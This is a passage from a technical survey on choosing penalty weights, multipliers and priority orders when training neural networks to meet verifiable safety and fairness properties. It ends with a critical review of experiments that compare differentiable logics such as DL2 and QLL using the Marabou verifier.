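A conversion factor can't correct for a loose bound the way it can for a difference in units. The true fairness violation here is zero, so the only factor that gives the right penalty is zero, which would remove the fairness property from training. Looseness also changes during training, as the network adapts to the method that computes its bounds. An exact penalty on a verified bound doesn't solve the problem either, because minimizing it with a large enough weight gives the best network whose bound meets the limit, which is a stricter requirement than the property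 itself.

The method used to compute the bounds therefore affects the balance between properties. A linear relaxation reduces the fairness penalty in this example from 1.0 to zero. Attacks distort the balance in the opposite direction, giving a property too little weight if the search misses its worst violations. If training uses an attack for one property and a bound for another, equal weights tend to favour the property with the bound.

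### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed weights obscure the meaning of a requirement. The limit 0.6 appears nowhere in $\cos x + c \sin x$, and writing $c(\sin x - 0.6)$ instead only subtracts a constant, which doesn't move the minimum. The same objective would serve for a limit of 0.1 or 0.9. The level the network reaches results from the choice of weight, so there is no stated level to check it against.

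They argue that this weakens accountability. Raising a limit visibly relaxes a requirement, so other people can contest it. Lowering a weight may relax the requirement just as much but look like routine tuning. In one of their examples, developers who are required to keep a classifier's fairness gap at zero let it grow a little to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy. A hinge penalty is less open to this criticism because it contains the limit, but a low weight still lets the network exceed that limit. Publishing the remaining violation for each property, next to its limit, would expose the problem under either method.

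The case for weighted sums is strongest when the requirement is a preference. Nobody may be able to say why a fairness gap of 0.049 is acceptable and one of 0.051 is not. Under a hard limit of 0.05, the first passes and the second fails, and reducing the gap from 0.049 to 0.001 brings no further reward. A weighted sum rewards that reduction and makes the trade-off explicit. If the penalties are in agreed units, weights of 10 for safety and 1 for fairness mean that the developers would accept 0.10 more unfairness to remove 0.01 of a safety violation, and anyone who disagrees can dispute those weights. Ramirez and colleagues accept this argument and recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold.

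Ramirez and colleagues also consider practical objections. Fixed weights need no special software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained methods, which adjust the weights during training, may oscillate or fail to converge. Meeting a limit on the training data also doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, although this is equally true of penalties. They reply that convenience does not justify making a non-negotiable requirement negotiable. This reply is convincing for a collision-avoidance rule, but much less so for a robustness radius that a researcher picked because earlier papers used it.

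A weighted sum can also be minimized when the requirements contradict each other. Suppose one property caps an output at 2 and another requires it to be at least 2.5. The constrained problem has no solution. Leaving the task loss aside, hinge penalties weighted 10 for the cap and 1 for the minimum put the output at exactly 2, which satisfies the cap and misses the minimum by 0.5. Squared hinge penalties with the same weights put it at about 2.05, which violates both.

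## How penalty weights are chosen

The severity of a violation can mean how far the network is from meeting the property, or how much harm follows. Kheterpal and Jeannin use the first sense in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, where they propose to penalise ACAS Xu networks by their distance from a region that earlier work proved safe. An output that exceeds its limit by 0.01 is a small violation in the first sense, but a grave one in the second if it turns an aircraft towards an intruder.

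The penalty $R_i$ measures the size of a violation, and a severity weight is supposed to account for the harm it causes. A single weight can do this only if harm grows in proportion to the violation, which is often false. Some work on driving therefore estimates harm directly. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a severity function estimates the harm of a collision from the speeds and the angle of impact, and the planner averages this estimate over the likely positions, headings and speeds of the other road user. The planner uses the average to choose a path, not to train a network, and someone still has to choose the severity function.

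### Ratings by experts or stakeholders

The most direct way to set severity weights is to ask people how bad it would be to break each property and convert their answers into weights. The conversion has to account for the units in which each violation is measured. Suppose raters consider an ACAS Xu violation of 50 ten times as bad as a fairness gap of 0.1. The weights are then $10/50 = 0.2$ for safety and $1/0.1 = 10$ for fairness, so the more serious property gets the smaller weight. The conversion also has to turn ranks into ratios. Someone who rates one violation 5 and another 1 on a five-point scale may only mean that the first is much worse, but using those ratings as severities would make the first exactly five times as bad.

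Driving benchmarks publish explicit severity scales, though they use them for scoring and not for training. CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. A program's score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by an infraction factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the factor by a fixed number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced this with

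$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ counts the infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient for their severity.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
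| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

CARLA lists the infractions in order of severity but gives no derivation for the numbers. In version 2.1, running four stop signs lowers the score as much as hitting one pedestrian, which few people would endorse. CARLA explains that it revised the scoring because entrants had learned to stop early. The revision did not come from a new view of harm, since the effect of a single infraction is almost unchanged. Under the old rule, a program that ran five red lights per route at a steady rate scored 16.8 for the full route, but 20.6 if it stopped after three lights and 60 per cent of the distance. Under the new rule those scores are 33.3 and 27.3, so the program does better by finishing. A training loss can be exploited in the same way, because an optimiser also tends towards the easiest way to lower the total.

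One way to justify penalty weights is to compare the scores they produce with human judgement. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States scored simulated driving on distance covered, position in the lane, weaving and speeding, with a different weight for each. They compared the scores with ratings from human evaluators and revised the metric until the two consistently agreed. This agreement supports the weights only for those raters and the kinds of driving they saw. The method also needs many rated examples, which are hard to collect for serious violations because these are usually rare. Ratings of harm are used more in training language models, where examples are easier to collect.

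### Balancing gradients

A second approach ignores harm and sets the weights so that no part of the loss dominates training. The best-known version comes from Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, who designed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. At each training step, the algorithm

1. measures $G_i$, the length of the gradient of the weighted loss $w_i L_i$, usually only for the last layer that the tasks share,
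2. divides each task's current loss by its initial loss, and divides that by the average over all tasks, which gives a number $r_i$ that is large for tasks that are learning slowly,
3. sets a target length $\overline{G}\, r_i^{\alpha}$ for each task, where $\overline{G}$ is the average of the $G_i$, and
4. moves each $w_i$ a little to bring $G_i$ closer to its target, then rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

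With $\alpha = 0$, every task gets a gradient of the same length. A larger $\alpha$ gives more influence to tasks that are learning slowly. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two artificial tasks that differed only in the scale of their outputs, 1 and 100. With equal weights, the large-scale task kept the other from learning, and GradNorm corrected this. On photographs of rooms, GradNorm gave lower errors than equal weights for depth, object outlines and surface directions, and added only about 5 per cent to the training time.

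Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan adopted GradNorm for their comparison of differentiable logics, because their earlier search over a grid of weights had been slow and unlikely to find good values. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used a simpler rule in their experiments with Quantitative Linear Logic:

$$w = \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}{\lVert \nabla R \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The penalty's gradient is then always half as long as the task loss's gradient, whichever logic produced the penalty. This is sensible for comparing logics, because otherwise one could perform better merely because its penalty values are larger.

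However, a severity weight is also a difference in scale, so the rule removes it. Suppose developers multiply a safety penalty by 10 before training. Its gradient becomes ten times as long, the rule makes $w$ ten times smaller, and the contribution to the training step is

$$w\, \nabla (10R) = \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}{10\,\lVert \nabla R \rVert}\; 10\, \nabla R = \alpha\, \lVert \nabla L \rVert\, \frac{\nabla R}{\lVert \nabla R \rVert}.$$

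The factor of 10 cancels, as would any constant factor with any number of properties, as long as the rule normalises each penalty separately. GradNorm also removes such factors once its weights have adjusted, because $r_i$ doesn't depend on the penalties' scales and the targets for $G_i$ depend on them only through a factor common to all tasks.

Developers can keep the severity weights by adding up the weighted penalties and normalising only the sum. They can also normalise each penalty first and then apply the severity weights by giving each property its own $\alpha$. With this second method, a weight of 10 gives safety ten times as much influence on training as fairness, even when the remaining safety violation is tiny and the fairness violation is large. The weight therefore no longer means that a safety violation is ten times as bad.

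When accuracy and the property conflict, an $\alpha$ below 1 favours accuracy. Take the output that should be at most 2 when the target in the data is 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the task loss pulls the output up with a slope of $2(3 - x)$ and the penalty pushes it down with half that slope, so the output still ends up at 3. In general, training under this rule can settle only where the gradient of the task loss is zero, because a penalty gradient half as large cannot cancel it. A large network may have many such points, and the penalty can steer training towards those where the property holds.

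### Searching over weights

Developers can also train a separate network for each of many weight combinations and compare the results. The best of these networks approximate the Pareto front, or at least the part of it that weighted sums can reach. Researchers have mapped such fronts for accuracy and robustness.

Trying every combination of ten values for three weights takes 1,000 training runs, and each further property multiplies that number by ten. The results for one network may also be a poor guide to the next. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) varied a penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 for networks meant to obey physical equations. In one case, raising the weight steadily reduced the violation but increased the prediction error. In another, the weight made little difference, and the violation was smallest near a weight of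 1.

For a single property, bisection takes less compute than a grid search. Ramirez and colleagues used it on a small handwritten-digit classifier that was limited to keeping at most 50 per cent of its connections. They started with one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the geometric mean of the closest values on either side of the target.

| Run | Penalty weight | Connections kept (%) |
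|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 |

It took seven runs of about eight minutes each, almost an hour in total, to get within one percentage point of the target. Most of that time was spent getting closer to the target, since run 2 already met the limit and run 7 is slightly above it. Ramirez and colleagues say that removing too many connections hurts performance, but the difference here was negligible, with training accuracy of 99.97 per cent in run 2 and 99.99 per cent in run 7. Getting close to the target would matter more on a harder task.

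A search doesn't remove the value judgement either, because somebody still has to pick one network from the front. In both of their comparisons, Flinkow and his co-authors picked the network with the highest product of prediction accuracy and the share of test inputs that satisfied the property. They measured that share with attacks in the earlier study and with a verifier in the later one. By this criterion, a network with 60 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent satisfaction (product 0.48) beats one with 90 per cent accuracy and 50 per cent satisfaction (0.45). The criterion treats all properties alike, although that ranking may be right for a collision-avoidance rule and wrong for a preference about which clothes a classifier may confuse.

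### Multipliers that adjust during training

Instead of choosing a weight, developers can state a limit $e_i$ for each quantity $g_i$ and let training find the weight. The usual algorithm, dual ascent, starts with every multiplier $\lambda_i$ at zero and alternates between two updates:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(g_i(\theta) - e_i)\big),$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - s\, \nabla\Big[L(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(g_i(\theta) - e_i)\Big].$$

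The first update raises a multiplier while the violation is above its limit and lowers it while the violation is below. The second is an ordinary training step with step size $s$. Setting the dual step size $\eta$ to zero keeps the penalty weights fixed.

In the earlier example of an output capped at 2, the best output for a weight of $\lambda$ is $3 - \lambda/2$. Suppose training finds that output before each multiplier update. With $\eta = 0.5$, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.88 and 1.16, approaching 2, while the output falls from 3 to 2.75, 2.56 and 2.42, approaching the cap.

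The final multiplier is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, in effect the price of tightening the limit. In the earlier problem of minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le e$, the best loss is $\sqrt{1 - e^2}$, so the price is

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{d}{de}\sqrt{1 - e^2} = \frac{e}{\sqrt{1 - e^2}}.$$

At a limit of 0.8 the multiplier is 1.33, and lowering the limit by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.013. At a limit of 0.1 the multiplier is 0.10, and the same change raises the loss by only about 0.001. The formula doesn't include how much harm a violation would cause. The multiplier is therefore zero for a property the network meets easily, even if violating it would kill someone, and large for a trivial requirement that conflicts with the data.

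On this problem, plain dual ascent oscillates or stops at one end of the range, because the objective is concave for any fixed multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by adding a damping term to the multiplier in proportion to the current violation. This term has the same gradient as a squared penalty, $\frac{K}{2}(g - e)^2$, where $g$ is the constrained quantity, $e$ is its limit and $K$ is the strength of the damping. With a limit of 0.6, the correct solution becomes a local minimum once $K$ exceeds about 2. They used damping equivalent to $K = 12$ and recovered the constrained solution at every limit they tried.

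### How much easier multipliers are to tune

Ramirez and colleagues also compared multipliers with fixed weights on a classification problem. They trained a linear model to separate two classes of 200 points each, while requiring it to give the first class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Without that requirement, the average is 50 per cent. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, once as fixed weights and once as dual step sizes.

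| Setting | Average probability of first class (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 1 | 54.2 | 99.5 |
| Fixed weight 2.15 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Fixed weight 4.6 | 88.9 | 50.3 |
| Dual step sizes from 0.00215 to 100 | 69.9 to 70.0 | 84.3 |

No fixed weight came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 dual step sizes did. The other five were zero and the four smallest positive values, which raised the multiplier too slowly to finish within 10,000 steps. The extra computation added about 5 per cent to the running time.

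The score of 15 to 0 depends on the grid. In the successful runs the multiplier ended at about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a working weight. Their test also left out hinge penalties, which most verification work uses. With a hinge penalty, the constrained solution is a local minimum for every weight above 1.83, including six of the 20 grid values. The experiment therefore shows only that a dual step size needs much less careful tuning than the weight in a plain weighted sum.

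Both this test and the one on connections use a small model and a single limit, on a quantity that training can calculate exactly. Neither tests a property that must hold over a region of inputs, where an attack may miss the worst violation or a bound may exaggerate it. A multiplier would then enforce the limit on the inaccurate measurement. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that multipliers fluctuate when training estimates the violation from small batches of data, and that damping adds more settings to tune. They point to larger applications, including fairness limits for 100 subgroups. The result arises because the limit determines which problem training solves, while the step size mainly determines how quickly. That reason should carry over to other problems, though the number of settings that work will differ.

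### When the limits conflict

That division of labour fails when no network can meet all the limits. Suppose again that one property caps an output at 2 and another requires at least 2.5. With equal dual step sizes, the output settles at 2.25, where each property is violated by 0.25, and both multipliers grow forever at the same rate. Dual ascent therefore splits the violation equally, even if violating one property does more harm than violating the other.

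If the cap has a dual step size ten times as large, the output settles at about 2.05, the same compromise as with squared hinge penalties weighted 10 and 1, so the step sizes act as severity weights. Units matter too, because measuring a quantity in percentage points instead of fractions makes both its violation and its gradient 100 times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying its dual step size by 10,000. When all the limits can be met, step sizes and units affect only how training reaches the solution, but here, where the limits conflict, they determine which property is violated more.

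A multiplier that keeps growing can be a sign that its limit is impossible to meet. Some implementations cap the multiplier. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026), which trains a small model to filter documents in place of a language model, keeps its multiplier between 0 and 300. The cap prevents the penalty from overwhelming the rest of the training objective, but once the multiplier reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed, hand-chosen weight.

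### Where the judgement about harm goes

A multiplier tracks accumulated violation. As long as it stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past differences between $g_i$ and $e_i$. Developers who care more about one harm than another therefore have to express this elsewhere, most naturally in the limit. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), lowering the limit on a driving agent's cost from 1.0 to 0.75 and then to 0.6 reduced the risks the agent caused, both in a version trained to consider other road users and in a selfish one. The limit of 0.6 reflects a judgement about acceptable risk that the algorithm cannot make.

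It also matters which quantity the limit applies to. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) trained language models under limits on an average and found that lowering the limit still left a long tail of large violations on individual examples. It instead sets a separate limit for each example. If one severe failure is worse than many slight ones, even a strict limit on the average is the wrong constraint.

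*Let the Agent Steer* (2026) deliberately uses unequal step sizes to tune the penalties in a commercial ranking system. It raises a weight with a step of 0.25 after a violation and lowers it with a step of 0.08 when the limit is met, on the grounds that a violation, such as a collapse in advertising revenue, does more harm than a limit that is slightly too tight. This makes the system more cautious, but the ratio of about three to one, like CARLA's coefficients, is based on a general impression of the relative harms.

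### A priority order instead of weights

The last approach ranks the properties instead of giving them numeric weights. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose this for ethical rules in AI systems. Each property is a yes-or-no test with a priority. To compare two possible actions, their program counts each action's violations at the highest priority level and chooses the action with fewer violations. It moves to the next level only if the counts are equal. Some properties are hard rules, and the program rejects any action that breaks one if an alternative breaks none of them.

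In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. The rules need no exception for lies that save lives, and the output still records the lie as a violation. If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority level, the program reports that its rules don't decide between them, so that a person can.

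The priorities only set an order. As Drechsler and Plump point out, 100 is not twice as valuable as 50, and replacing the two numbers with 7 and 3 would change nothing. This removes the problem of units and the need to say how many times worse one harm is than another. Verification can use a similar ranking. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) groups a network's possible outputs into levels, so that mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign counts as a lesser failure than mistaking it for a speed limit sign. The verifier can then report which level a counterexample violates. Marzari et al. acknowledge that the grouping depends on the analyst's judgement.

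A serious drawback of strict priority is that no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a single higher-ranked one. Drechsler and Plump rank respect for autonomy above truthfulness, privacy and keeping commitments, so an action that breaks all three lower rules is preferred to one that slightly infringes somebody's autonomy. Because the tests are yes-or-no, leaking one address counts the same as leaking a million. Within a level, an engineer who splits one property into two doubles its influence on the count. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total order may be too rigid and suggest partial orders or thresholds.

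Fixed weights can reproduce a strict priority order for yes-or-no properties, but not for the violation sizes that gradient descent needs. With eight yes-or-no properties, each on its own level, weights of 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1 reproduce the order exactly because each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones. With violation sizes, even if the top level has 1,000 times the weight of the next, a violation of 0.001 at the top counts for less than a violation of 2 at the level below. Enforcing the order literally doesn't solve the problem, because two networks almost never have exactly the same violation at the top level. Training would keep making tiny reductions in the first property's violation and never reach the second. The practical remedy is to treat the top property as satisfied once its violation falls below some tolerance, but somebody again has to choose that limit.

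Drechsler and Plump have not yet solved the problem of choosing penalty weights. Their program chooses between actions that another system proposes, and they leave verifier-guided training to future work. A follow-up paper, *Secure Formal Raising* (2026), calls the proposal a starting point, not an established account of how to develop AI.

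## Experiments that test logical losses with a verifier

Theory gives conflicting reasons to expect some differentiable logics to train better than others. As late as February 2026, Affeldt and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which logic suits this kind of training. The direct way to find out is to train the same network with each logic and then use a verifier to measure how often the property holds. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan did this in 2024 for DL2 and a fuzzy comparison rule, as did Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues in 2026 for QLL and six alternatives.

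### The 2026 comparison

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes, shoes and bags) and 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. The networks had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two ordinary layers. The authors kept them this small so that the verifier could cope. They trained on one property at a time, and repeated each run with five random seeds:

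- **Clothing/footwear** (Fashion-MNIST, radius 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). For a picture of clothing, the correct label must outscore sandal, sneaker and ankle boot. For a picture of footwear, it must outscore five kinds of clothing.
- **Classification robustness** (radius 0.2 on MNIST). The correct label must outscore every other label.
- **Score threshold** (radius 0.1 on MNIST). The correct label's raw score must be at least 0.7. The paper calls this "strong classification robustness", although it is the weaker requirement, since another label may still score higher.
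- **Dice** (radius 4/255). "Not-Both" forbids predicting two opposite faces of a die together, and "Exactly-One" requires one face from each opposite pair.

They then measured accuracy, as well as the share of test images on which an attack found no violation and the share on which the verifier Marabou proved the property. Marabou had 30 seconds per image and checked a fixed random sample of the test images. One version of the attack maximised the logical loss used in training, and the other always maximised QLL's loss. The table gives percentages averaged over the five seeds. "Temporal logic" is Varnai and Dimarogonas's version, and both it and QLL use a softness parameter of 5.

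| Property | Logic | Accuracy | Withstood attack, own loss | Withstood attack, QLL loss | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear | none | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | Temporal logic | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | none | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
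| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| | Temporal logic | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Score threshold, MNIST | none | 97.6 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | Temporal logic | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| | QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
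| Dice, Not-Both | none | 83.8 | – | 56.5 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| | DL2 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| | Temporal logic | 83.8 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | 0.9 |
| | QLL | 82.9 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 2.4 |

The paper's introduction gives 97.4 per cent for QLL on clothing/footwear, which is the result at hardness $p = 1$, the best of four settings. The 87.2 per cent in the main table is the result at $p = 5$, which that table uses throughout. At $p = 1$, accuracy was 84.4 per cent, three points below ordinary training. The introduction also quotes temporal logic at its best setting, 28.4 per cent, so the comparison is even-handed, but choosing settings by their test results inflates both figures.

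Flinkow and his co-authors overstate QLL's lead when they write that it consistently beat every other logic. Temporal logic tied with it on the score threshold and was slightly ahead on Not-Both at the setting in the table. With each logic at its best setting, the two were nearly level on Not-Both, at 82.9 per cent for QLL and 82.4 for temporal logic. On Exactly-One, QLL reached 14.7 per cent and temporal logic 10.6, a difference of about three images in a test set of 68.

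### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attack can miss the worst input in a region, so the share of images that withstand it is only an upper limit on the share that satisfy the property. These experiments show that this limit can be surprisingly loose. With DL2, the attack found no violation on 99.8 per cent of the clothing and footwear images, but Marabou found violations on about 32 per cent of its sample.

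Most of this gap comes from the loss that the attack maximises. DL2's loss is flat wherever the property holds, so an attack that starts there does little better than random sampling. The effect is clearest with the fuzzy logics. On MNIST, with product logic, random points in the box satisfied classification robustness 95.3 per cent of the time, and attacking the logic's own loss lowered this by only one percentage point. When the attack used QLL's loss, which still slopes where its value is below zero, the same networks withstood it on 0.3 per cent of the images.

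The flat loss also impairs training, which uses the same search to find violations to correct. If the search returns an input where the property already holds, the penalty is zero and the network learns nothing from that image. The logical loss can therefore be close to zero even when the network violates the property on most images.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan had found the same gap in 2024. They trained a similar small MNIST network to keep the correct label's raw score at 3 or more within a radius of 0.4. The DL2 network withstood every attack. With the same 30-second limit, Marabou settled 356 of 500 images, proving the property for 73 and finding counterexamples for the other 283. They attributed the discrepancy to attacks that fail for reasons other than robustness, such as badly chosen settings. The flat loss is a more specific explanation, and the later results with QLL's attack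 support it. It also casts doubt on attack results that no verifier has checked. In *A General Framework*, for example, Flinkow and colleagues report that DL2 raised resistance to attack on MNIST from 0.5 to 92.4 per cent, and they acknowledge that such methods give almost no formal guarantees.

Better theory has not closed the gap. Capucci and colleagues proved a theorem that gives every value of QLL's loss a logical meaning, but it applies only to the formula at a single input. It does not cover the condition "for every input in this box", which still has to be approximated by searching for a bad input. They hope to extend the logic with quantifiers that integrate over a region.

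### What the unknown answers hide

For QLL, timeouts account for nearly all of the remaining difference between the attack and proof results. On clothing/footwear, Marabou proved 87.2 per cent and left 12.0 per cent undecided, so it found counterexamples on just under 1 per cent, which agrees with the attack.

Attack and verifier together bracket the true share. For DL2 on clothing/footwear it lies between 31.0 per cent, the share proved, and about 62 per cent, the share that withstood the stronger attack. For QLL it lies between 87.2 and 99.0 per cent. The two ranges are about 25 points apart, so QLL's lead does not depend on how the timeouts would have turned out. The brackets don't overlap for classification robustness on MNIST either: 10 to 23 per cent for DL2 and 46 to 68 per cent for QLL. (They are approximate, since the attack ran on the whole test set and Marabou only on a sample.)

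How a study counts timeouts can change its results considerably. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan left them out of the denominator and reported 20.5 per cent for DL2 (73 out of 356), but the figure is 14.6 per cent of all 500 images. Including timeouts also lowers the result for their fuzzy network from 9.2 to 5.4 per cent. Leaving timeouts out assumes that the hard cases would have turned out like the easy ones, and there is no particular reason to think so. In the 2026 figures, a timeout counts as not proved. If timeouts had been left out, DL2's 31 per cent on clothing/footwear would have been about 49 per cent.

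Whether a verifier times out also depends on the network. A network that meets a property by a wide margin is usually easier to verify than one that barely meets it, because looser bounds are enough for a proof. If the aim is a certificate, a network that can't be proved safe is a failure even if it is safe.

### How much five seeds can show

QLL's average of 46.0 per cent for classification robustness has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five seeds. A standard 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about 17 to 75 per cent, so 46.0 is a very rough estimate. DL2's average is 10.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Since none of the five results can be negative, one DL2 run must have reached at least 46 per cent, as high as QLL's average, while the other four totalled only about 6 points.

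The same kind of interval for QLL's lead over DL2 here runs from about 3 to 68 points, but it assumes normally distributed data, which DL2's results plainly are not. QLL is probably better on this property, but the size of its lead is too uncertain to quote. The lead on clothing/footwear is much better supported, with an interval of roughly 32 to 80 points.

Part of the spread in QLL's result seems to come from the verifier. The share of images that withstood attack varied by only 4 points between seeds, while the share of unknown answers varied by 29. The five networks were probably about equally robust, but some were harder for Marabou to decide within 30 seconds. At half the radius, where Marabou almost never timed out, it proved the property on 88.2 per cent of images, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

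### Which explanations the experiments support

The best evidence concerns **the range of the loss**. The score threshold involves no "and" or "or", so temporal logic and QLL both train on the difference between 0.7 and the score, and their results are identical. DL2 trains on the same difference but replaces negative values with zero. That change alone lowered the proved share from 93.4 to 24.2 per cent on MNIST and from 99.0 to 15.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

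The poor results for hinge penalties could come from either of two effects of the cut-off. It flattens the search for a bad input, and it stops the parameter update from rewarding a margin. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues suggest that the missing slope in the search matters, along with a better match to the range of cross-entropy, but they did not test these separately. Searching with the uncut difference and then applying a hinge penalty to the result would show how much of the damage comes from the search alone. Because each network had only one property to learn, these experiments also could not expose the main weakness of losses that go below zero, which is that a surplus on one property can hide a violation of another.

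**Shadow-lifting**, the requirement that every part of an "and" keep a positive slope, has weaker support than the paper claims. The paper argues that the poor results of the fuzzy logics confirm its importance. But product logic is shadow-lifting and scored 0 per cent on classification robustness, the same as Gödel logic, which is not shadow-lifting. DL2 is also shadow-lifting, but on Exactly-One it reached only 3.2 per cent, below the 6.2 per cent of networks trained without any logic. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a traffic-sign classifier to keep groups of related signs together. The classifier trained with product logic withstood attack on 92.8 per cent of images, slightly less than with Gödel (93.6) or Łukasiewicz logic (94.2). The three researchers concluded that strong gradients matter more than shadow-lifting.

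On Not-Both, the rows for Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match the row for ordinary training to the last digit in accuracy, proved share and unknown share, at both radii tested. The logical loss apparently had no effect on those networks, as would happen if its gradient were zero throughout, so these fuzzy results may not test the logics.

**Softness** was part of the case for QLL, because its "and" approaches the exact maximum as $p$ grows. If being closer to the maximum helped, a larger $p$ should do better. On clothing/footwear, the proved share was 97.4, 90.4, 87.2 and 88.0 per cent for $p$ = 1, 2, 5 and 10. The standard deviations were around 12 points for all but $p$ = 1, so these results aren't firm evidence of a decline, but they show no sign of a benefit. The authors say their experiments don't conclusively separate the effect of softness from that of the loss's range.

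The reason QLL beats temporal logic on some properties remains conjectural. The paper plots both gradients against the gradient of the exact maximum and finds that the temporal logic gradient points further away from it. This difference is a property of the formulas, and no experiment connects it to the verification results.

The experiment also lacks an important control, because the networks labelled "none" in the table had no training against attacks. At $p = 1$, QLL's loss for classification robustness is ordinary cross-entropy, and training on it at the worst input found is the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. At $p = 5$, the loss is the same except that the scores are multiplied by five and the result is divided by five. So for this property, the experiment can't distinguish the benefit of the logic from that of adversarial training.

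### The penalty weight, and what changed after 2024

In 2024 Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan set the penalty weight with GradNorm. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues instead kept the logical loss's gradient half as long as the task loss's, and did not tune this ratio for individual logics. A fixed ratio removes the differences in scale, but the logics can still end up at different points on the trade-off between accuracy and the property. On clothing/footwear, QLL lowered accuracy by 2.2 points compared with ordinary training, and DL2 lowered it by 0.5. With a higher ratio, DL2 might have gained more proofs while losing about as much accuracy as QLL. A fairer test would vary the ratio for each logic and compare the resulting curves.

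In other respects the later study is clearly better. The 2024 tables give a single figure per setting, taken from whichever of the last epochs had the highest product of accuracy and resistance to attack on the test images. The 2026 tables give averages and spreads over five seeds, report timeouts separately, and include one attack that is the same for all logics. The verifier also checked properties containing "and" and "or", whereas in 2024 it had checked only a score threshold. Verification took almost nine days, compared with under four days for training. The networks are still tiny, and the authors describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

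### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Even a proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out that a network can meet a score threshold by raising the scores of all labels at once, which does not keep the predicted label stable. This may be why QLL reached 99.0 per cent on the threshold property for Fashion-MNIST but only 23.2 per cent on classification robustness for the same images.

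Rules of the form "if A then B" caused worse failures. In 2024 the same researchers trained a classifier for ten kinds of object with rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog must be at least as probable as frog". With Łukasiewicz logic, the rule held under attack on 97 per cent of images, up from 37 per cent, but the network's accuracy fell from 63 per cent to 19 per cent. The network had learned to give "cat" a low probability even for pictures of cats, so the rule no longer applied. With DL2, the rule held on only 62 per cent of images, but accuracy stayed high at 66 per cent.

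## Experiments with robustness and fairness penalties based on verified bounds

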